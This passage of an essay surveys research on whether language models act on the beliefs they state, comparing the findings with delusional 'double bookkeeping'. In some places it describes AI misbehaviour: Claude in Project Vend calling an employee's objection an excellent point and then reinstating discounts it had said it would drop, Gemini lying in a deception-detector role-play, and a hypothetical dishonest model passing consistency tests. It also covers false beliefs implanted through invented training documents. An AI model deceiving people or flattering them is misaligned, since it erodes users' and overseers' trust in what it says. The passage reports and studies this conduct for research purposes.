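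Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets of three. For example, a model had to decide whether to screen a patient under one of these instructions or offers:

- Screen if the probability of kidney disease is at least 33.3 per cent.
- Missing the disease is twice as bad as screening a healthy person.
- Consider a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

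These are the same decision for anyone who weighs only the expected results. A bet that gains r points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1 ÷ (r + 1). Smolin and Wilder set r at 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of about 33, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

They then assumed that one number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. The probability the model reports varies around z. For each yes-or-no decision,

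logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β logit(z), with β greater than 0.

The logit of a probability q is the logarithm of q ÷ (1 − q). β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Together, α and β set the threshold for answering "yes", and β determines how sharply the model switches from "no" to "yes" around it. The formula is deliberately simple because a sufficiently flexible one could encode almost any behaviour in a single number.

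Smolin and Wilder mainly tested whether z could predict answers they had not used to estimate it. They estimated z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, the numerical probability alone achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

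This is fairly strong evidence that the capable models did not use one estimate for talking and another for deciding. If they had, their probability judgements would have predicted their decisions badly. Adding a second underlying number should also have improved the predictions, but it made almost no difference.

However, good predictions don't mean that a model's choices were right given its beliefs. Imagine a model that assigns three patients probabilities of 20, 50 and 80 per cent. For each patient, it is offered a bet that gains two points or loses one, and it accepts only the bet on the third. Its choices follow the order of its probabilities, but it has turned down a bet on the second patient with an expected gain of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points. Smolin and Wilder found errors like this in weaker models, which often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent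 decision that was worded differently. Of the three models whose thresholds they illustrate, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to following the instructions.

They also checked for sufficiency, using the inferred degree of belief instead of a single stated probability. In the most capable models, the average discrepancy was below 5 per cent on their measure. Because they inferred the belief partly from the decisions themselves, this version of the test is easier to pass than the one Yamin and colleagues used.

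Smolin and Wilder report more favourable results than Pal and colleagues, probably because Smolin and Wilder's strongest models are much newer, their questions did not include a market price that could change the model's estimate, and they judged models by the order of their choices. A model could do well by that standard and still bet on the wrong side of many markets. Even so, their comparison across models and GPT-5's improvement with more reasoning suggest that the gap between statement and choice shrinks as models become more capable.

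### Why passing doesn't prove belief or honesty

An agent can pass the sufficiency test without believing anything. Yamin and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports a random number as its probability and then chooses at random. It passes because its choices contain no information about the outcome, and therefore none that is missing from its statements.

Monotonicity and Smolin and Wilder's predictions are harder to satisfy by accident, but a simple spreadsheet could satisfy them. It might calculate a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, print the score as a percentage and recommend screening whenever it exceeds 10 per cent. Its statements and choices would match perfectly, yet few people would say it believed the patient was ill. Some philosophers, known as interpretationists, think that having beliefs consists in being predictable in roughly this way, though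 they would probably require a wider range of behaviour than a spreadsheet has. The experiments can't settle whether they are right, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

The revised paper by Yamin and colleagues includes a proof that if a set of statements and choices meets both conditions exactly, there is some possible agent, at least approximately rational, that holds the stated beliefs and would produce the same data. Meeting the conditions therefore shows that the stated beliefs could be genuine, but not that the model under test is such an agent.

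A dishonest model can pass these tests if its choices match its false statements. Suppose a model had enough information to put a patient's risk at 80 per cent, but always stated 30 per cent and chose as if the risk were 30 per cent. It would pass, because the sufficiency test can detect hidden information only when that information influences the choice. Failing does not prove dishonesty either, since a model may be bad at expressing what it has worked out as a number.

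One possible test of honesty is to change how the model expects to be scored. Yamin and colleagues told models in one condition that their score would depend on the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting illness as 1 and health as 0. This rule rewards exaggeration. If someone believes the risk is 30 per cent and reports r, the expected penalty is 0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r, or 0.3 + 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 0. GPT-5 with high reasoning did not exaggerate. Its answers differed from its usual ones by about 6 percentage points on average, less than the variation of about 9 points when it answered the same question repeatedly. It may have reported honestly despite the incentive, or it may not have worked out what the rule rewarded. Llama's answers changed by about 22 points, so its stated belief depended much more on how the researchers asked for it.

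### What separate conversations leave untested

Asking for the belief and the choice in separate conversations stops a model from choosing an action merely because it fits a number the model has just written. But the two answers may then come from different lines of reasoning, so a model can fail the sufficiency test even if it always acts on what it believes.

Suppose a model usually estimates a 20 per cent chance of illness for some patients and 40 per cent for others, but its estimates vary by about 10 points from one conversation to the next. It will sometimes give patients from both groups an estimate of 30 per cent. When it diagnoses these patients in a new conversation, it will probably give the second group a higher estimate again and diagnose them as ill more often. If its usual estimates are accurate, more of the second group will in fact be ill. The model's diagnoses will then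 contain information that its stated estimates lack, even though it withheld nothing. Variation of about 10 points was typical in the experiments by Yamin and colleagues, so this could account for some of the failures they found.

Smolin and Wilder studied how a model's answers to the same case vary, using two mid-range models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Probability judgements also predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning, sometimes much better. A mismatch between a belief stated in one conversation and a choice made in another may therefore mean only that the model reached different conclusions each time. It is also less clear whether the belief belongs to the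 model in general or to the model in one conversation.

Even in this experiment, the model did not state a probability and then act on it, because it generated each answer separately, starting from the same reasoning. Double bookkeeping is puzzling partly because the patient can accuse the nurses and eat their food at the same table. To test for this in a model, researchers would have to have it state its belief and then choose in the same conversation, with the statement still in its context.

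Stating a belief may change what a model does. When Pal and colleagues made models state their confidence explicitly, most became more consistent about which answers they defended. This makes it harder to interpret agreement between a model's stated beliefs and its choices within the same conversation. A model that writes "30 per cent" and then acts accordingly may be acting on a belief, or it may be producing text that fits what it already wrote. Disagreement would be more informative, because the model would be acting against a statement in its context.

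These experiments also ask for one decision at a time, usually from a list of options, and the decision has no effect on the patient or the money. A model's choices might match its stated beliefs in these experiments but not in an agentic setting, where it takes a series of actions and has to deal with their effects.

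## When language-model agents state one thing and do another

In an agentic setting, a language model often writes out its reasoning before each action, so that reasoning is in its context when it acts, unlike in the tests that asked for beliefs and choices in separate conversations. Researchers have reported mismatches under names such as "knowing-doing gap", "know-act gap" and "knowledge-action gap", but these names cover at least four different comparisons. Suppose an agent in a maze has a wall to its left.

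- **Written reasoning against action:** it writes that left is blocked and up is the best move, then moves left.
- **Report against action:** it says there is a wall to its left when someone asks, but moves left when it has to choose a move.
- **Declared value or commitment against conduct:** it says it will check for walls before every move, then stops checking.
- **Decoded information against output:** a program that reads the model's internal activity can tell that there is a wall, but the model moves left.

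Decoded information involves no assertion. If the model has never said anything about the wall, its move does not contradict any statement.

### Written reasoning and the action that follows it

The term "knowing-doing gap" is most useful for a model's failure to choose the action it has correctly reasoned is best. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues measured this gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) using a bandit task. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from several coloured buttons. Each button gives random rewards around a hidden average. On each press, the model must choose between the button that has given the best rewards so far and another that might be better.

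A standard solution scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for being unfamiliar. In Schmied and colleagues' worked examples, the bonus is √(1/n), where n is the number of times the player has pressed the button. A button with an average of 0.54 after four presses scores 0.54 + 0.50 = 1.04. One with an average of 1.13 after three presses scores 1.13 + 0.58 = 1.71, so the player should choose it. Untried buttons have an infinite score, so the player tries them first.

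The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Over 64 games, the model correctly identified the highest-scoring button 87 per cent of the time. But when its reasoning was correct, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of cases it made what the researchers call the greedy choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 64 per cent.)

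By these definitions, the greedy choice differs from the best one only when the model has never pressed the best button. In most of the failures, therefore, the model works out that it should try a new button, then presses a familiar one. When Schmied and colleagues had the agent try every button once at the start, the 27B model did almost as well as the standard method. This suggests that it can usually act on what it knows about the buttons once it no longer has to explore.

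Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 by reinforcement learning, which strengthened whatever reasoning and choices earned more reward. Both versions then came closer to the reward that ideal play would earn, and the 2B version tried more of the buttons. When it received an extra reward for pressing an untried button, the share it tried rose from about 50 to 70 per cent. The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap. This is plausible, but they measured the gap in the 27B model, which they did not train, and their main evidence of improvement is higher reward and more exploration. A model could learn to press new buttons without following its own calculations any more closely.

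*PaperGuide* (January 2026) reports a more direct comparison in a similar game with three options. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned correctly on 13.7 per cent of steps and chose the right option on 41.6 per cent of those. PaperGuide-7B, a model trained to read scientific papers efficiently, reasoned correctly on 16.5 per cent of steps and chose the right option on 50.3 per cent of those. Choosing at random would be right a third of the time, so correct reasoning seems to have had only a modest influence on either model's choices. Both models reasoned correctly so rarely that some of their correct answers may have been lucky.

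Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 both date from 2024, and Schmied and colleagues call for research on frontier models. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues tested a somewhat newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and found that what it wrote strongly influenced what it did. They gave the model a text map of a small maze, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole map, wrote out its reasoning and moved one cell up, down, left or right.

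To test whether the reasoning affected the moves, the researchers took part of the reasoning from one decision, attached it to the map from another where the model had chosen a different move, and made the model choose immediately. On average, the model gave a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, and 13 to 17 per cent to the move it had originally made on that map.

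The researchers could also change the model's choice by adding a single sentence claiming that its second choice was correct. The model switched every time if it had been less than 70 per cent sure of its eventual move, and 62.5 per cent of the time if it had been at least 95 per cent sure. A neutral sentence changed its choice less than 10 per cent of the time.

Okcu and colleagues made the model choose a move at many points during its reasoning and found that its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the text explicitly announced the move, the preference had settled earlier, typically about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) before the announcement. The early reasoning seems to help form the decision, while much of the later reasoning comes after the model has decided. A sentence late in the reasoning may therefore match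 the action without having caused it.

### Reports and actions

The same maze study includes three clear cases of a model acting against its own report. Okcu and colleagues closely examined 13 decisions, including three in which the model had tried to move into a blocked cell. They showed the model the same map again, with varying amounts of its original reasoning but not its final move, and asked about the cells around its position. In all three cases, it correctly reported that the direction it had chosen was blocked.

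These cases resemble the man who says his food is poisoned and eats it. But the researchers selected them because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often such mismatches happen. The researchers also point out that the model gave its reports in separate runs, which may bring out information it did not use when it moved. Similarly, a driver who misses a turning may recognise the right road when a passenger asks about it, even if she wasn't thinking of that road when she drove past.

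A larger part of the study shows that the model's choices could get worse while its reports stayed accurate. At many points in its reasoning, Okcu and colleagues asked the model about six facts, such as whether it had the key and where the nearest walls were. Its preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six reports remained correct.

However, an agent can know where the walls are without knowing the best route. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, also from October 2026, addresses this problem by pairing each of an agent's decisions with separate factual questions about the same situation. In some of its tests, the answers to those questions are enough to determine the right action. The paper reports that every strong system it tested, including a reasoning model, erred mainly by acting wrongly despite knowing the facts.

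It also finds that these errors are of several kinds. Sometimes the model fails to combine the facts, sometimes an irrelevant cue distracts it, and sometimes it chooses the wrong next goal. A model that fails to combine the facts never reaches a conclusion about what to do, so it has not acted against its own conclusion.

A gap between reports and actions can also appear when the only action is answering a question. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of more than 15,000 science questions with mistakes in them. In one, a collection has 543 club cards, and Jake takes 561 of them and returns 111. GPT-4 calculated that 93 were left. When the researchers asked it whether the question had a problem, it pointed out that Jake had taken more cards than there were.

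The table shows how often each model recognised the flaw in a question. The hint was an instruction in the prompt to mention any problem that prevented a valid answer.

| Model | Just answering | Answering with a hint | Judging whether the question is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

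These scores come from flawed questions only, so a model that called every question flawed would get 100 per cent in the last column. The figures may overstate how well the models could tell good questions from bad ones. More importantly, the models may not have noticed a flaw until someone told them to look for one. When Ahn and colleagues compared 646 pairs of GPT-4's answers, they found that in about 35 per cent it had gone straight to the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25 per cent it had answered only the part of the question that made sense. A model that didn't check has not asserted one thing and done another in the way the man at lunch does when he makes his accusation and eats anyway. The study, from March 2026, also used older models and a single exchange, so it is weak evidence of how current agents behave over many steps.

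*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, June 2026) reports a broader test of 18 models, including recent ones such as gpt-5.5 and deepseek-v4, on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required outside tools, such as a source of live weather data. Others, such as translation, required none, and mixed tasks combined both kinds. In one condition, the model could not carry out the task and had to say which tools it needed. In another, it could use tools as it liked.

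Li and colleagues calculated a directional gap by taking the percentage of tasks on which a model named the right tools but used the wrong ones, and subtracting the percentage on which it did the reverse. A positive gap means that the model named the right tools more often than it used them.

| Model | Tasks that need tools | Mixed tasks | Tasks that need no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-235b, without reasoning | 42.58 | −4.35 | −37.18 |
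| qwen3-235b, with reasoning | 1.96 | −9.16 | 6.28 |
| deepseek-r1, with reasoning | 44.51 | 25.27 | 10.30 |
| claude-sonnet-4.5, without reasoning | 10.00 | −5.97 | 8.55 |
| claude-sonnet-4.5, with reasoning | 3.87 | −13.92 | 33.67 |
| gpt-5, with reasoning | 15.81 | 72.55 | 35.67 |
| gpt-5.5, with reasoning | 6.12 | 55.98 | 35.43 |

The most striking improvement was in qwen3-235b, whose gap between judgement and action fell from 42.58 to 1.96 when it reasoned, though only on tasks that need tools. The fall is not an artefact of the subtraction used to calculate the gap, since the share of these tasks on which the model judged correctly but acted wrongly also fell, from about 44 to 4 per cent. Without reasoning, however, the model's judgements were almost always right on tasks that needed tools but right only 8 per cent of the time on tasks that needed none, so it seems to have judged that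 nearly every task needed tools. The original gap may therefore reflect this tendency more than knowledge that the model failed to use.

The results for gpt-5 are stronger evidence of a mismatch because its judgements varied correctly with the task. Of the tasks that needed no tools, it recognised 94 per cent as such, but on 39 per cent it judged correctly and used tools anyway. On mixed tasks, it judged correctly and acted wrongly 74 per cent of the time. The newer gpt-5.5 showed the same pattern, with a somewhat smaller gap on mixed tasks. Reasoning also increased claude-sonnet-4.5's gap on tasks that needed no tools, so reasoning does not reliably make actions match reports.

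Even gpt-5's behaviour may be less inconsistent than it looks. A person can truthfully say he doesn't need a calculator for a sum and then use one to check his answer. Using a tool after stating that it is unnecessary is inconsistent only if the agent is also trying to avoid unnecessary work. Skipping a tool after stating that it is needed is a clearer mismatch, unless the model has found another way to do the task.

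### Declared values and broken commitments

Statements of values or intentions differ from reports of fact. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values models declared with the advice they gave. For each of up to 4,941 personal dilemmas, a model said whether its advice should encourage, discourage or remain neutral towards each of ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement. It then advised the person, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning. Another language model judged which values the advice supported.

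The researchers scored how well the advice matched the declared values on a scale from 0 to 1, where random labels would score about 0.3. The table shows the results for the 500 dilemmas given to all four models.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

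Reasoning made the match slightly worse for three models and slightly better for Gemini-3-Flash. In GPT-4o, values such as power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final advice. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", the appearance of principled reasoning without matching behaviour.

The low scores don't necessarily mean that the models violated their declared values. If a model said its advice should encourage both security and tradition, but its answer mentioned only security, the researchers counted its silence about tradition as a neutral stance, and so as a mismatch. Good advice to a worried student can hardly promote every value the adviser thinks relevant. The study, published in May 2026, also calls this advice an action, although the models only produced text and none had to act on its values in an agentic setting. Gemini-3-Flash was the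 newest of the four models tested.

Anthropic's 2025 experiment Project Vend produced something closer to an ordinary broken commitment. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model offered Anthropic's employees a 25 per cent discount, even though they made up nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned the policy, the model said the employee had made an excellent point. It later announced a plan to simplify its prices and get rid of discount codes, but it was offering discounts again within days.

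In this record, the model stated a plan and later acted against it, but it may not have had the plan in its context when it offered the new discounts. An agent that runs a shop for weeks produces more text than it can read at once, so it may lose an earlier decision unless it writes a note and rereads it. Forgetting a plan is different from remembering it and acting against it. Customers also kept asking for discounts, and Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. Newer Claude models ran the shop in a second phase later that year, so the episode is not evidence about the latest systems.

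Reports of agents exceeding their instructions are examples of this gap only when the agent had acknowledged the instructions or promised to follow them. If a developer tells an agent not to delete any files and it deletes one without having done either, it has broken the developer's rule but hasn't contradicted any statement of its own. A later apology doesn't show that the agent had accepted the rule beforehand, because the agent may be inferring from the log what it should have done. The best evidence would be a log in which the agent states the rule and then breaks it while that statement is still in its context.

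### Information that a model holds but does not express

The largest reported gaps are often between a model's output and information that researchers decode from its internal activity, usually with a probe, a small program that learns to predict a fact from that activity. In March 2026, Basu, Patel and colleagues applied a probe to Qwen 2.5 7B in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave the model 400 descriptions of patients and messages from patients, of which 144 involved a medical hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. In its written answers, the model flagged 65 of these hazards (45 per cent).

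Given one hazardous case and one harmless one, the probe would rate the hazardous one as more dangerous 98.2 per cent of the time. Basu and colleagues subtract 45 from 98 to get a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. But the two figures measure different things. The 45 per cent is the share of hazards the model flagged, whereas the probe's score measures how well it ranked pairs of cases, which does not depend on the threshold for flagging a case.

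The researchers' keyword search also made the gap look larger, because it missed many answers that recommended urgent action without using those keywords. An improved search raised the share of hazards counted as flagged from 45 to 73 per cent.

The hazardous and harmless cases also came mostly from different sources. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for research, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only this difference in source would score about 83 per cent. The actual probe scored considerably higher, so it probably detected medical information too, but its score overstates how much information about hazards the model contains.

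Okcu and colleagues' main measure also relies on decoded information. They define the belief-action gap as the expected value lost by an action compared with the best action under the agent's estimated belief. In symbols, it is

max over a of Σ q(s) v(s, a) − Σ q(s) v(s, a*),

where q(s) is the probability that the agent is in situation s, v(s, a) is the value of the position that move a leads to from there, and a* is the move it actually makes. The sums run over all possible situations. The probabilities come from probes, not from anything the model reported. The values come from a method that infers what an agent prefers from its choices.

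In an invented example, a probe gives a 90 per cent probability that the agent is in cell A and a 10 per cent probability that it is in cell B. Moving up is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, while moving left is worth 0 from A and 2 from B. The expected value is therefore 1.8 for moving up and 0.2 for moving left. If the agent moves left, its belief-action gap is the difference, 1.6.

Over 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. In situations absent from the probes' training data, the gap also fell, from 0.316 without reasoning to 0.199 with it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs.

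However, the gap can fall even if the agent's behaviour does not improve. Suppose the probe in the example becomes less certain and puts the probability of cell A at 60 per cent. Moving up is then worth 1.2 and moving left 0.8, so the gap for the same move left falls from 1.6 to 0.4. The probes in the study did become less certain after the model reasoned. In unfamiliar situations, they identified the model's exact position 34.8 per cent of the time before it reasoned and 13.1 per cent afterwards. A broader measure, which compares each move with the best one for every possible situation, fell only from 0.681 to 0.582.

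The inferred values are another weak point. Okcu and colleagues estimated them separately for moves with and without reasoning, so the two averages may not be on quite the same scale. The estimated values predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves without reasoning and 45.2 per cent with it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four moves. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action may therefore come from error in estimating the model's preferences.

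Information that a probe can decode may also have little effect on what the model does. Basu and colleagues tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the model's internal activity. The most successful method on Qwen corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Another method found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but strengthening the 20 most relevant ones didn't change whether the model flagged any of the hazards. In the maze, pushing the model's internal activity towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. These failures don't prove that the models never use the information, since the researchers may have changed the wrong part of the activity. But they make it risky to call decoded information a belief that the model has failed to act on, because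 the information may never have guided the model's actions or its words.

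## Whether the gap in language models is double bookkeeping

I know of no author who has compared these gaps in language models with double bookkeeping, so the comparison that follows is my own. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) borrows the word "delusion" from psychiatry but uses it for something different. In that paper, an "LLM delusion" is a wrong answer that a model gives with more confidence than it has, on average, in its right answers. Such answers made up between 20 and 69 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's errors on a set of trivia questions, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Models also tended to repeat these answers when the researchers asked them to reconsider, much as patients keep their delusions. But the models only answered questions, so the study can't show whether a confident error guides action.

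### Five criteria

A model's behaviour would closely resemble that of the man who gladly ate the food he said was poisoned if it met five criteria:

- Sincere assertion: the model states the claim as its own view and isn't playing a part or trying to mislead anyone.
- Conviction: it keeps the claim when someone challenges it.
- Lasting conflict: it acts against the claim on many occasions, so the mismatch isn't just a slip.
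- Ability: it could do what the claim recommends.
- A second view: a different, ordinary picture of the situation explains what it does instead.

Even the man at lunch may not meet all five, since Parnas and colleagues don't record how he answered objections.

Experiments on action have best tested whether a model was able to act on what it asserted. In the button game, pressing an unfamiliar button was no harder than pressing a familiar one, and the agent in the maze could have moved in any open direction. The evidence of lasting conflict is weaker. GPT-5 often used tools on tasks for which it had said they were unnecessary, but each task started anew. None of these studies followed a model through a long task in which it kept asserting a claim and acting against it.

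A second view is the part of double bookkeeping with the least evidence in language models. The man at lunch treats his food as ordinary food, but an agent that reports a wall to its left and then moves left hasn't shown that it takes the way to be open. If it took the way to be open, its later moves should fit a map without the wall, and nobody has shown that they do.

For single decisions, the evidence counts against models holding a second view. Smolin and Wilder inferred one degree of belief for capable models, and it also predicted the models' answers on subjects not used to fit the formula and their decisions when these were worded in new ways.

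Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues did find two incompatible contents in one model at once (*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, 2026). They asked Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions that came with a false hint, such as a claim attributed to the BBC that the capital of France is New York. While the model reasoned, they measured how easily they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from its internal activity. The more dominant content predicted the final answer, and strengthening one of the two produced the matching answer in 67 to 85 per cent of cases.

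But these contents competed to determine a single answer, whereas in double bookkeeping the delusion governs what the patient says and the ordinary view governs what he eats. The researchers counted the final answer as the model's action, so their experiment could not have found such a division.

### True statements that go unused

In most of the model cases, the statement is true and the action is a mistake, as when an agent correctly says there is a wall and then walks into it. In double bookkeeping, by contrast, the patient says something false but acts sensibly.

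We therefore have to explain different things in the two cases. The patient's eating is easy to understand, because he is hungry and the food is safe, but we need to explain why he says it is poisoned. The agent correctly reports a wall, so the puzzle is why it moves left. A good explanation of one may not help with the other. The two cases also call for different remedies. A clinician would be relieved that the patient doesn't act on what he says, whereas a developer wants the agent to act on its report.

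The agent is more like the woman in Dutta's example, who sincerely argues that spiders are not deadly but screams when she sees one. Even that comparison is limited, because fear explains her scream and we have no reason to think anything similar explains the agent's move.

A closer counterpart to the patient would be a model that asserts something false and defends it, but acts on the truth. Researchers can look for one by giving models false beliefs.

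### Implanted beliefs and role-play

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers compared putting the claim in the model's standing instructions, editing the parts of the network associated with the fact, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents written as if the claim were true.

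They then gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. To test its conviction, they told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The table summarises the results and adds the clinical pattern for comparison.

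| Case | Uses the claim in tasks | Keeps the claim when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in the instructions | Usually | Often not |
| Edited network | Seldom | Seldom |
| Training on documents, plausible claim | Usually | Usually |
| Training on documents, absurd claim | Less often | Less often |
| Patient with double bookkeeping | Seldom | Usually |

None of the methods typically produced the patient's combination. A model with the claim in its instructions shows almost the opposite pattern, because it acts on the claim but gives it up in an argument. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen such beliefs by training a model to adopt whatever facts its instructions contain. This worked better than instructions alone, but the model still gave up the beliefs when someone pushed back over several turns.

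Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it really weakens with the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It had both a false view and a correct one, but the false view guided its work and the correct one appeared only when it was looking for mistakes.

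Passing these tests doesn't rule out role-play, because an actor who stayed in character would also use a claim and defend it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that describing a situation to a model can easily lead it to role-play. One honesty test casts the model as a secret agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering stare, as if it were writing a story.

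Smith and colleagues then told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself. After prompts like the secret agent's, it almost always dropped the character. But when its instructions had simply said that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. The researchers think these instructions changed what Gemini believed about itself. They doubt that it was just obeying, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. I find this suggestive but not conclusive, because "pretend" implies a role that can later be dropped, so a model that was only following instructions might also respond differently to the two versions.

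### Moore's paradox

Sincerely asserting something normally involves believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that you present yourself as believing that it is raining when you assert it. The man who told an interviewer that he had two families, and that this was unbelievable, came close to saying such a sentence.

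In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested whether 12 language models recognise the absurdity. They told each model that a woman called Robin had sincerely said something like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether this made sense. Overall, the models accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

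In another version, Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and then added her own comment. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence, it rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. The models therefore distinguish asserting something from just saying the words.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the models do this by recalling a rule about such sentences rather than working out what Robin believes. Suppose Robin has good evidence that the gate is closed but believes it is open. Most of the models expected her to say it was open and ruled out the paradoxical sentence. But when the researchers gave the same models that sentence and asked what might explain it, the models treated this situation as a possibility. Some also named Moore in most of their written reasoning.

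The mismatch is not decisive, because a listener who hears something strange may have to consider explanations that seemed unlikely beforehand. More importantly, the study doesn't test whether models are sincere, because all the questions were about Robin. A model can correctly treat her assertions as committing her to beliefs without having any beliefs behind its own assertions.

### How the views of delusion apply to models

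To apply the motivational explanation, we would have to know what a model wants. Smith and colleagues point out that knowing any two of belief, desire and action helps us work out the third. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, but with a model we are unsure about both its beliefs and its desires. Researchers could offer a larger reward for acting on a statement and see whether the model then acts on it more often.

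Lack of drive also probably doesn't explain the agent's move into the wall, since moving up takes no more effort than moving left. Flat affect, hopelessness and fear of staying in hospital have no clear counterpart in a system that may not feel anything. Frith's idea that some patients have trouble acting on their own goals is easier to apply, because it doesn't require feeling. A model that decides to try a new button and then presses the one with the best rewards so far seems to fail in a similar way.

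Applying the view that delusions are imaginings to language models requires a way to tell a model's beliefs from its other states. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, start from the idea that a false belief is defective but a false imagining is not. A model trained only to predict text might develop an accurate internal picture of the world. But the picture would be there to help predict text, so a false one that did this better would not be defective. They conclude that such a model has no beliefs, but that further training that rewards truthful answers could give it some.

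This suggests one way a model's actions could fail to match its words. If developers reward true statements in conversation and completed tasks elsewhere, truth may be the standard for what the model says but not for what guides its actions. But human raters can only reward answers that seem true to them, so even the model's statements may be aimed at approval.

Gemini's insistence that it was Qwen looks a little like the mistake Currie describes, in which a patient takes something they imagine for something they believe. But Currie's explanation requires that the patient has lost the sense of producing their own thoughts, and we don't know whether a model has that sense in the first place.

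Belief is also hard to distinguish from acceptance. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes are too crude to tell them apart. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with the practical stakes. They therefore recommend changing the context, the evidence and the stakes, and observing what the model does.

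The results of Slocum and colleagues support this advice. A standard probe classified most of the claims in the model's instructions as true, although the model often abandoned them when challenged. Its attitude to those claims looks more like acceptance than belief. But the model uses the claims in its work and drops them in argument, which is the reverse of Frankish's patient, who uses his delusion in argument but often does not act on it.

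In-between belief easily describes the model with two laws of gravity, which has some of the dispositions of someone who believes the false law and lacks others. But Schwitzgebel's dispositions include conscious experiences, so a system without experience could be at most a borderline believer, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing*. If models have no experience, everything they say would express at best an in-between belief, even when they act on it perfectly. The term "in-between belief" would no longer distinguish the cases where words and actions conflict. To use it that way, researchers need what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call narrow dispositionalism, which leaves experience out of the definition of belief.

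The second-reality view is the hardest to apply to language models. Parnas and colleagues trace double bookkeeping to a disorder of selfhood, so their explanation requires a self that can be disturbed. Gallagher's comparison with the theatre applies more easily, because a model can treat a claim as true within a story and drop it when the story ends, but that is just role-play.

### Which entity holds the belief

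When the man at lunch accuses the nurses and eats their food, the same person does both. With a language model, it is less clear who or what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder mention three candidates: the trained network, a single instance of it with a particular text in its context, and a persona that it adopts.

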